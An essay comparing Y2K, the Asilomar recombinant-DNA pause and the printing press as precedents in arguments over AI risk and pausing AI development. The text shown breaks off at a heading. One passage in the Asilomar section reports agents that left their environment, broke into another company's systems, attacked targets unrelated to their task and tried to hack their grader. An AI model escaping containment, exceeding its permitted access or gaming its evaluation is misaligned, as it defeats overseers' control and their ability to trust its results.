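The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), an office created under the United Nations with World Bank money, listed the main fears in its final report. Payroll, benefit and banking systems might stop, or keep running and pass wrong figures to other systems. Power stations, telephone networks and hospitals relied on embedded chips, small processors built into equipment, some of which tracked the date. Military warning systems might mislead the forces using them. Officials also worried about panic, including bank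 runs and hoarding of medicines. Some organisations expected whole power grids to fail in the northern winter, though experts never agreed on how likely that was.

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. There was no agreed way to count the worldwide cost. The Cooperation Center estimated that private organisations had spent $200 billion, while a Newsweek journalist put all global spending at $500 billion.

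Hundreds of faults became known after midnight. A bank's date problem delayed $50 million in Medicare payments for a day, 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and a court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. Seven nuclear power plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. The committee could not verify every incident or trace each one to Y2K, but it concluded that none had caused serious disruption.

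Its list was incomplete, because companies and governments had no reason to publicise their own failures. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents at all, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

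Some of the damage came from the repairs. Thomas cited a botched Pentagon fix that stopped the processing of satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, after which only a trickle of data came from five satellites for several days. In Milwaukee, a phone company's Y2K update put so many errors in the government listings that the company had to reprint them.

### The case that it was a false alarm

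In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, the Australian economist John Quiggin counts himself among the few "Pollyannas" who had expected a non-event. He thought that organisations should repair systems where exact dates were critical, but that elsewhere the date bug deserved no more effort than any other bug and the best policy was usually to "fix on failure". At the time he was on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, yet the official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

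His best evidence is that those who did little to prepare also avoided disaster, including schools, small businesses, and countries such as Italy and Russia. Most experts in the English-speaking world had expected their own large organisations to cope and other countries to suffer. Governments had warned travellers to avoid places such as Italy and Russia, and had withdrawn non-essential embassy staff.

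The Pollyannas also predicted this, which counts for more than explaining it afterwards. They had noticed that the research firm Gartner expected around 30% of failures to occur before 2000, and that 1999 was passing without a serious incident.

Official reports support part of his case. The Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", and the Cooperation Center found no significant difference yet between the results of early and late starters. The most frightening part of the forecast, made in late 1998 and early 1999, was that 2 to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, so the forecast was at least 2,000 times too high.

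Both bodies nevertheless judged the money well spent. Each had spent a year or more urging people to repair their systems, so their verdict isn't independent. Quiggin complains that almost no serious peer-reviewed research evaluated the threat or compared the costs and benefits of different responses.

### The case that repair prevented a disaster

The best evidence on Thomas's side comes from tests run before 2000, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a quiet New Year. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks used for payroll also failed. In 1998 operators of a Swedish nuclear plant tested the date 1 January 2000, and the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the bug would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles.

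Thomas argues that countries and companies that started late benefited from everyone else's work. Automated tools cut the price of repairing a line of business code from one or two dollars in 1996 to a few cents, although experts had expected a shortage of programmers to push it above four dollars. Large firms had also pressed their suppliers to correct shared software and equipment. The Conversation makes the same argument about South Korea and Russia, which critics cite as countries that did little. Suppliers released patches worldwide, which protected people who had made no effort of their own.

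The Senate committee also gave some less flattering reasons. Many organisations set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty overnight. The committee also suspected it had underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999.

The Cooperation Center's defence of the spending is weaker. It answered critics with an index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, and said the real differences were much smaller than they appeared. But the index ran from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria. Falling repair costs may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

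The test results are also limited as evidence, because Thomas's list of failures doesn't show how many tests found nothing. A commenter on Quiggin's post who had worked on a Y2K project recalled that a team might check 100 systems without finding a fault, then find one in the 101st that was either trivial or far-reaching. The Swedish reactor did fail, but it failed by shutting down, which in January would have been expensive but not a nuclear accident.

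Quiggin and Thomas disagree less than the titles of such articles suggest. Quiggin accepts that the repairs succeeded in large organisations with critical systems. When another commenter said banks would be sued if they miscalculated capital gains tax, Quiggin replied that such calculations go wrong all the time and people mostly fix them afterwards.

Fixing on failure makes sense if faults turn up one at a time, but Y2K could have produced them all in the same week, when everyone would have needed the same programmers. A software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems in the 1990s told Quiggin that the samples were perishable and some tests were urgent, so a breakdown would also have left a backlog to clear. Whether fixing on failure would have worked depends on how many large systems would have failed together.

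### What a quiet day can show

When prevention succeeds, no disaster happens, so the danger looks as if it had never existed. This is called the *preparedness paradox*. It also affects later arguments. According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite Y2K as proof that experts can't be trusted.

The paradox is a reason not to dismiss a precaution merely because nothing happened, but it gives no reason to believe the precaution worked, since a useless precaution against an imaginary danger would also be followed by no disaster. Likelihood ratios can show how strongly an uneventful day counts as evidence in different circumstances.

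Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that the Y2K threat was serious, meaning that a great many important systems would have failed without repairs. This person then learns that a group of systems had little trouble when the date changed. The numbers below are invented.

| Systems that had a quiet day | Chance of quiet if the threat was serious | Chance of quiet if it was minor | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the threat was serious, starting from 50% |
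|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Unrepaired, with no outside help | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Unrepaired, but helped by shared patches | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |

Good repairs make a quiet day likely whether the threat was serious or minor. For repaired systems, the probability of a quiet day is 0.8 if the threat was serious and 0.95 if it was minor. The ratio is 0.84, so a quiet day should hardly change anyone's belief about how serious the threat was. Calm at a large American bank with repaired systems is therefore weak evidence for either side.

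Quiggin's argument is strong because it draws on unrepaired systems, which are much more informative than repaired ones. If the threat was serious, most unrepaired systems should have failed, so a quiet day among them has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. Someone who began at 50% should now think there is only a 10% chance that the threat was serious.

Thomas's reply in effect changes one number, the chance of a quiet day. If other people's patches and tools raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.56, and belief falls only to 36%. The quiet is still evidence of a false alarm, but much weaker evidence. Most of the disagreement about Y2K is therefore about how much other people's work protected the unprepared.

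The record doesn't settle that number, but it narrows the question. Countries that repaired their systems cheaply in late 1999 belong closer to the first row of the table than to the second, even if they had done little by the summer. Small businesses are a better test. The Senate committee's list includes a report that finance, personnel or production systems malfunctioned at more than 15% of France's small businesses. If that is even roughly right, many small firms had faults and coped with them, which supports the strategy of fixing systems when they fail more than the idea that the bug was imaginary.

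The evidence was also stronger for some Y2K threats than for others. There is strong evidence that date faults would have disrupted payrolls, cards and billing, because people saw such systems fail in tests and in daily use. By the end of 1999, the evidence that embedded chips would bring down power grids was weak. A reasonable reading is that repairing the big data-processing systems prevented a lot of trouble, while the end of civilisation was never likely and some of the money was wasted, though nobody has measured how much.

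The same arithmetic applies to other non-events, including the absence of harm from recombinant DNA since Asilomar.

### From Y2K to AI

Accelerationists can cite Y2K as a scare that experts and the press inflated. The LessWrong post cites it as an example of humanity dealing competently with a technical danger, and expresses hope that preventing harm from advanced AI will go the same way. Each argument has to show that the reason Y2K turned out well also applies to AI, which is difficult because Y2K had a known date, fault and repair.

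The Y2K date was known in advance and could not be changed, so managers had a deadline to budget for, and everyone would soon find out who was right. Warnings about AI have no such date, and the people who give them disagree by decades about the timing.

The fault was also easy to state and test for. Anyone could set a clock forward and see what would happen to an unrepaired system. The LessWrong post compares Y2K with the Covid pandemic and suggests that this ability to see the consequences of doing nothing must have been decisive. Researchers can test existing AI models, but they have no comparable way to see how a much more capable successor will behave, and the argument is mostly about models that don't exist yet.

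Programmers knew what a repaired system looked like. By late 1999 governments were fairly confident there would be no disaster, because they had watched the repairs being completed. AI researchers have proposed many ways to keep a superintelligent system doing what people intend, but they haven't agreed that any of these methods would work.

The post lists two more advantages of Y2K over the pandemic. Y2K had a definite end, and it had no adversary, so a bank that had fixed its systems did not then face a new variant of the bug. AI looks more like the pandemic on both points, so the post's explanation of why Y2K went well is a reason to doubt the hope it expresses.

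Commercial incentives differ too. A bank gained nothing by keeping the date bug. Auditors warned clients that they might not approve the accounts of companies with uncertified systems, and Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until they complied. An AI company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

These differences matter to both camps. Someone who expects AI to be safe because Y2K was quiet must assume either that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute, or that developers will find a fix in time. Someone who expects coordination to succeed because it succeeded in 1999 must explain what will replace the deadline and the clock test. Y2K supports the more modest conclusion that many governments and rival companies can cooperate on a technical problem when each would suffer from ignoring it.

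### Crying wolf

Y2K also comes up when people accuse safety advocates of raising false alarms. At a New York Times DealBook Summit, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world. Kevin Roose, the columnist who moderated the discussion, thought people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended.

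Safety advocates answer Guo by looking at what people feared. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers insane. New Yorkers demanded that electricity companies bury their overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents. Some of these worries were foolish and others sensible, but they concerned local harm, and there is little sign that credible experts expected trains or electricity to destroy humanity. Many prominent AI researchers do take human extinction seriously. They may be wrong, but their concern weakens any list of past scares that mixes fears of local harm with fears of extinction.

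Safety advocates reply to Roose that asking for strict rules isn't the same as predicting a catastrophe. A person can want every new bridge inspected without expecting the next one to collapse. Critics seldom cite a dated prediction that a named model would cause disaster. The advocates concede, though, that some of them proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, and that this damaged their credibility.

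If the danger lies in systems far more capable than those released so far, an uneventful release was about equally likely whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and Roose's observation is almost no evidence about superintelligence. It does count against the view that the released models themselves were likely to be catastrophic.

However, if no year without a disaster can count against a warning, outsiders can't check it, and they have some reason to lose patience with it. The Y2K forecasters risked looking foolish on 1 January 2000. Some safety advocates now accept a looser deadline. They say it will be fair to accuse them of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by the mid-2030s.

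### The PHP emergency of October 2026

AI has since produced its own disputed non-event. In April 2026, *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) applied the Y2K name to the wave of serious security flaws that AI coding agents were finding in common software. On 21 October, the PHP Foundation released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a server. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites.

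By the next day attackers had made millions of attempts to exploit them, and Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no attempt succeed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency, said its planners had expected attackers to move much faster.

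The patches can't have done much to keep the first days quiet. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, cites a count from 22 October of more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and only about 1 million on a fixed one. In Y2K terms, nearly all the systems were still unrepaired, so the early quiet was fairly informative and suggested that the flaws were hard to exploit on ordinary servers. Experts told Greig that most of the public attack code worked only in laboratory conditions, partly because of an older defence that randomises where a program's data sits in memory.

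The quiet was also incomplete. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 24 October attackers ran 35 commands on decoy servers belonging to a researcher, Adel Karimi, who cautioned that his setup favoured the attackers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that two days later there was still no widespread exploitation, and security companies were backing away from their initial warnings. But the head of the security firm Trail of Bits said that his company had an unreleased attack that worked against normally configured servers.

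By 29 October, the security firm Dream had described a campaign against 24 firewalls and attributed it to a Chinese group. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers installed a way to regain access to 22 of them, then left those alone and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream also found signs that the attackers had used AI models.

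Irei (2026) was still asking on 3 December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether this had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. An accelerationist can point to the millions of failed attempts, and a safety advocate to the patches and the services that went offline. They have the same problem as Quiggin and Thomas, and a further one because attackers can keep improving their methods, whereas the year 2000 arrived only once. A quiet week in October was therefore weak evidence about November. A count of the servers that stayed unpatched through the autumn, and of how many of those attackers broke into, would be better evidence on Irei's question than the quiet.

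## Asilomar 1975: a successful pause or an unnecessary one

In 1974, biologists paused some of their own experiments because they were afraid of organisms that nobody had made yet. They could not test for the danger the way anyone could test a computer for the Y2K bug, by setting its clock forward. People still disagree about whether the pause protected anyone.

### From a phone call to federal guidelines

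*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) begins in 1972. The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford had joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and planned to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course, and a teacher there, Bob Pollack, rang Berg to ask whether he realised how dangerous it was. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and decided not to go ahead.

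In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much simpler way to join DNA from any two organisms. Berg's method had required rare skills, but almost any laboratory would soon be able to use this one. Scientists at the meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy appointed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Many scientists doubted that the fears were justified, but all of them complied.

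The moratorium was meant to allow time for a conference, which took place at Asilomar in February 1975. About 140 scientists came, with a few lawyers and journalists. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told NPR that the scientists queued for a payphone during breaks, mostly to tell colleagues at home about the advances they had just heard of (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if an engineered organism hurt somebody. This scared the audience, and Grace thinks it helped to produce recommendations the next day. The organisers hadn't wanted a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations.

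The recommendations matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. They set out four levels, plus a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. Some precautions were physical, such as barriers and laboratory procedures. Others were biological, such as using strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. An experiment could move to another level if it came to look more or less dangerous.

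In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biology, turned these principles into guidelines and made them a condition of its funding. It expected to loosen them as evidence came in, and it did. By 1995 most experiments with recombinant DNA were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them.

### The pause as a precedent

Safety advocates like this history because the scientists saw a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped, wrote rules and went back to work about seven months later, and the field then flourished. Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* tells readers who use insulin to be grateful for Asilomar, because engineered microbes now make the drug. Those readers probably owe more to recombinant DNA than to the meeting, but insulin is good evidence that a short pause need not end a technology's development.

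The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, copied the 1975 conference's method and venue. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where they produced 23 voluntary "Asilomar AI Principles". On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which cited those principles and called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, but the leading labs did not pause.

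Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that the institute followed the steps of 1975 in a different order. Berg's committee called for a pause so that experts would have time to write rules, whereas the institute published its principles first and asked for a pause years later. The biologists also postponed particular experiments until a conference that was already expected, while the letter covered every model above a certain power and asked for "at least" six months, with no fixed end.

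Amodei now supports slowing down, but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so using them to study those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better use of Asilomar than simply pointing out that scientists once stopped, because Berg's colleagues also had specific work to do during the pause.

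### The pause as a mistake

An accelerationist can reply that the pause was unnecessary. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* cites Berg's own observation that researchers have worked with recombinant DNA since 1975 without any major reported incident. If the danger was imaginary, the moratorium and the strict early guidelines only delayed useful research.

Some of the scientists at Asilomar already thought the pause was unnecessary. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique with Boyer, complained of "almost religious fervor" and said that people who disagreed were afraid to speak. Boyer called the conference a nightmare and couldn't sleep. Their complaints are a reason to doubt that the vote showed everyone's real opinion. Both men also had a lot to lose from restrictions, since their work later earned the first biotechnology patent.

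The most famous dissenter was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. He had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium, but at Asilomar he voted against the organisers' document, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Grace's source for Watson's change of mind is a recollection published in iBio Magazine in 2011, which says he had become "totally opposed to any kind of regulation". Lawyers at the meeting warned him that an accident could close Cold Spring Harbor, the laboratory he ran.

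People who cite Watson's regret are citing a judgment he had reached by February 1975, while the moratorium was still in force and before the long safety record existed. He may well have judged the risk better than Berg did, but he was working from the same thin evidence.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, took a different view when he and LeCun answered the pause letter on 7 April 2023, in an online event titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng notes that many of the letter's writers had cited Asilomar, and calls the containment rules of 1975 "a good idea". His reasons are that researchers were working with monkey viruses, a new disease might have escaped, and even the most powerful governments can't shut off a pathogen once it is loose.

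Ng accepted the safety advocates' account of Asilomar but didn't think it applied to AI. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, because it would have to outsmart billions of people who didn't want it to escape. He thought this implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. He also thought governments could make companies turn off their servers if an AI system did cause harm. LeCun agreed that the escape scenario was implausible, but he didn't discuss Asilomar. He called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism" and wanted governments to regulate products instead.

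Later events have weakened the first of Ng's two critical differences. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its development work in response. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

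Ng's other point, that people can switch AI off, is stronger. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. Shutting down one company's servers would then no longer be enough. AI would share the feature of viruses that made Ng approve of containing them.

### Was the hazard absent or contained?

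Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI and so had an interest in finding a success. She read histories and documents from the period and interviewed the geneticist George Church and two of the organisers, Berg and David Baltimore. MIRI warned readers that nobody had separately checked her conclusions.

Grace found that the moratorium, the conference and the guidelines all achieved their designers' immediate goals, but that the dangers "appear to have been close to non-existent". Scientists still disagree about whether the participants could have known this at the time.

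As with Y2K, the absence of harm after a precaution is weak evidence that the precaution was unnecessary. But here, much of the research that caused no serious harm took place in laboratories with little protection. The disabled strains of *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. The NIH also kept relaxing its rules while researchers made enormous numbers of new DNA combinations, and nothing serious happened. Biologists have since learned that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, so the experiments were less novel than they seemed in 1974.

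I find it hard to read this record as a case of successful containment, and apparently Grace did too. For ordinary experiments, the accelerationists are probably right that there was little to contain. The record is less informative about the most dangerous experiments, because restrictions on those lasted longest. It also concerns accidents, which are a separate problem from someone deliberately engineering a pathogen.

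That doesn't show the pause was a bad decision. A scientist in 1974 could have thought a disaster unlikely and still wanted to spend seven months checking, because the possible harm was so large. Grace makes this point, but adds that people who thought the risk even smaller made the better forecast. The strict early rules also had a benefit that didn't depend on the feared organisms. Asilomar forced scientists who had come to biology from other fields to learn how to handle microbes. They had been arriving without that training, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues.

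A harder question for safety advocates is whether the rules would have worked against a real hazard. Grace asks the reader to imagine that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half of them, but if an escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the end by only about a month. Moderate precautions are therefore valuable against harms that people can survive repeatedly, but nearly useless against a harm that would end civilisation the first time it happened.

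Grace couldn't tell whether a more frightening assessment would have led the scientists to stop for longer. Many of them wanted to avoid outside regulation and get back to their experiments, and several noticed that people tended to think their own work safe and other people's risky. Pollack, whose phone call had led to the pause, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

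Grace also compared Asilomar with efforts to make AI safe, checking it for six features that seemed to make those efforts unpromising. Asilomar shared four to some degree. The danger was new and complicated to assess, most of the precautions would be useless if the danger wasn't real, and nobody could safely learn by trial and error. Asilomar differed on the other two because many of the field's leading scientists were worried, and the feared experiments were possible immediately, not fifteen or more years away.

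Both differences have shrunk since 2015. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results. Amodei now estimates the time until some serious dangers in months. Asilomar is therefore a closer match for AI than when Grace examined it, but the closer match also raises the possibility that AI experts are worried about nothing.

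### What the biologists kept off the agenda

Supporters of the first two readings judge Asilomar by its effect on safety and research. Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study how societies govern science, are more interested in who made the decision.

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of gene splicing in weapons. He said the first involved values and politics and would obscure the technical discussion. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* mentions that the organisers also invited few experts in public health or the environment, and that public interest groups took no part. That left the question of how to keep the organisms in the laboratory, which molecular biologists could claim to answer by themselves.

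Hurlbut argues, in Blue and Hogan's summary, that this model "gets democracy wrong" because the people who make a technology decide which of its risks count, and everyone else hears about the problem together with the solution. Hurlbut thinks a shared idea of the public good should shape technologies, not only the people who stand to profit from them. He and Jasanoff have proposed new global institutions to bring in a wider range of views.

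The organisers and their critics agree about most of the facts. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions. Many participants wanted to keep legislators out, and the lawyers encouraged them. Capron recalls the warning that if scientists weren't careful, people less informed and less sympathetic to their enthusiasm would step in. Congress later took an interest, but there was never any federal regulation apart from the NIH guidelines. Berg also thinks the presence of journalists kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting, which is a fair point, although the journalists had no say in the decisions they reported.

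Cambridge, Massachusetts, did give outsiders a say. It imposed its own ban on the research, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* connects the city's hearing with the rise of the modern biotechnology industry, so public control does not seem to have destroyed the field there.

The narrow agenda also limited the safety benefits. A commenter in Kumar's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that the moratorium held in the West but did nothing to stop the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons. A meeting about laboratory accidents was never likely to affect that programme. An AI agreement that covered only the companies willing to attend would likewise fail to restrain the others.

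Blue and Hogan think the Future of Life Institute repeated the faults of the 1975 conference by holding an invitation-only conference and issuing voluntary principles. Their criticism applies both to safety advocates who would let a small circle of experts decide when to pause and to accelerationists who would leave the decision to the companies.

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, in February 2025, took the complaint seriously. The historian Luis Campos, who led the planning, said the meeting was an attempt "to grapple with some of the challenges and criticisms" of the original, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. About 300 people came, many of them researchers born after 1975. The biologist Michael Imperiale told NPR that putting the experts in a room was completely appropriate in 1975, but that he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide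 how science moves forward.

Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the anniversary meeting produced no single formal statement. Agreement is easier among 140 people with similar training and interests than among everyone a technology affects. The narrow membership of the 1975 meeting, which Hurlbut and Jasanoff object to, may be part of the reason the pause held.

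Some biologists still support moratoriums. Kate Adamala, who attended the 2025 meeting, belongs to a group that has called for one on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Such organisms might evade the immune system. Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, so the moratorium would require almost nobody to stop current work.

### A small field and a competitive industry

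Imperiale gave another reason why 1975 would be hard to repeat. He said in Michigan Public's report that so few people did such work in the 1970s that things could be kept more or less under control. The astronomer Martin Rees has also suggested that a voluntary consensus would be harder today, because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. In 2000, veterans of Asilomar met there again and concluded that the original model no longer worked, partly because so many genetic scientists now had a financial interest in the outcome.

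Nobody enforced the biologists' moratorium, which began in 1974, two years before the NIH made the guidelines compulsory for the people it funded. This doesn't quite support the idea that they stopped because the government paid them. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines even after 1976, but according to Grace, they followed them more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply.

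But following a safety rule is easier than stopping. A drug company that installed better containment could continue its research and sell the results. In 1974 there was hardly anything to sell, so a scientist who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival but didn't risk losing customers or investors. The lack of a market probably mattered more than the source of the funding.

AI companies face a commercial version of this problem. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes it as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

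On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-part plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement the same day.

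Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. They alleged that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to "collective restraint", which is what the biologists practised in 1974.

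The suit doesn't establish that there was an agreement, and public support for a proposal may not amount to one. But Amodei had already raised the legal worry in his essay, where he wrote that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

At Asilomar the threat of lawsuits encouraged caution. Dworkin frightened the scientists by explaining how they could be sued if their experiments hurt someone, and they went on to write rules. AI companies could also be liable for harm, but agreeing on a slowdown might get them sued as well. Berg's committee also had no paying customers to complain about slow progress.

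Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the plaintiffs in the consumer lawsuit, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies controlled its safety. His argument is close to Hurlbut's objection to Asilomar. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

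Either would give the companies something like the common rule the NIH gave biologists in 1976, which no laboratory had to adopt alone. They are unlikely to get it from the White House for now. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

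## The printing press: the cost of banning it and the cost of its spread

Johannes Gutenberg had a working press in Mainz by about 1450, and over the next fifty years his apprentices, and people they had trained, carried the technique to some 200 European cities. Printers never met to agree on a pause, so people today argue about whether the spread of the press did more good than harm, and about what happened to the Ottoman Empire, which supposedly refused it.

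### LeCun's argument

In March 2024, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that he expects AI assistants to make humanity smarter and thinks the printing press is the nearest precedent. He argued that cheaper books gave more people a reason to learn to read, and that reading made them smarter, which led to science, democracy, the Enlightenment and the American and French revolutions.

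He grants that the press caused harm. The first thing people read was the Bible, and they noticed that it might not mean what their priests had told them. Europe then had 200 years of religious conflict. But he doubts that anyone today would call the press bad overall.

LeCun contrasts this with the Ottoman Empire, which he says banned the press for 200 years, though only for Arabic. He had assumed the sultans wanted to protect religious dogma and their own control. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, told him they were also protecting a powerful corporation of calligraphers. LeCun then asked whom a ban on AI would protect today.

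In the United Nations keynote that Belshaw transcribed, the speaker compares limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the press in the 15th century, and calls it "medieval obscurantism". He thinks people have greatly overstated the risk that open models will help someone make a bioweapon. He is more afraid of a future in which a handful of companies supply everyone's information.

In this analogy, AI models that anyone can download correspond to cheap books, and regulators correspond to the sultans. The analogy holds only if access to knowledge produced the gains and the sultans' refusal to allow printing did the damage. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

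### What the presses did for cities

Economists had looked for an effect of printing on national productivity and incomes and found none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead. He used catalogues of early books to identify 205 cities that had a press by 1500, then compared their growth with that of similar cities without one. He allowed for other advantages, such as harbours, rivers, universities and secure property rights. Income figures are missing for most of these cities, so he used population as a sign of prosperity. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants.

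Between 1500 and 1600, cities with early presses grew 60% faster than otherwise similar ones. By one estimate, a city with an early press was about a fifth larger in 1600 than a comparable city that had been the same size in 1500. In the century before 1500, when most of these cities did not yet have a press, they had not clearly grown faster than the others.

Printers might still have picked towns with good prospects, so Dittmar looked at each city's distance from Mainz. In the 1450s only a few men there knew the trade secret of casting metal type, which required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. As they and their apprentices travelled outward, places near Mainz tended to get presses first, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz had no clear relation to a city's growth before 1500 but a strong one afterward. Dittmar found no significant effect when he repeated the analysis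 using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

Measured this way, an early press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century, which would make printing responsible for 68% of all urban growth in the period. That is hard to believe, and Dittmar acknowledges that the figure may be too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from almost no effect to roughly a tripling in city size.

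The gains were concentrated in ports, although only 16 of the port cities in that comparison had early presses. Dittmar thinks merchants there could make especially good use of what printers sold. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for boys who hoped to go into trade. The first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494.

This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that cheap access to useful knowledge made places richer within a few generations, but it doesn't support his claim about the French Revolution.

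Dittmar's figures also reflect some of the harm that followed the spread of printing. On simple averages, print cities grew by 20 percentage points more than other cities over the century to 1600, but by only 7 more over the three centuries to 1800. In Germany, where printing began, they fell behind, partly because the Thirty Years War of 1618–48 emptied many flourishing towns. Dittmar treats the war as connected to printing, because Protestants had relied on the press to spread the Reformation. After he accounted for other differences between the cities, print cities in Europe as a whole kept their lead.

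### The witch-hunter's manual

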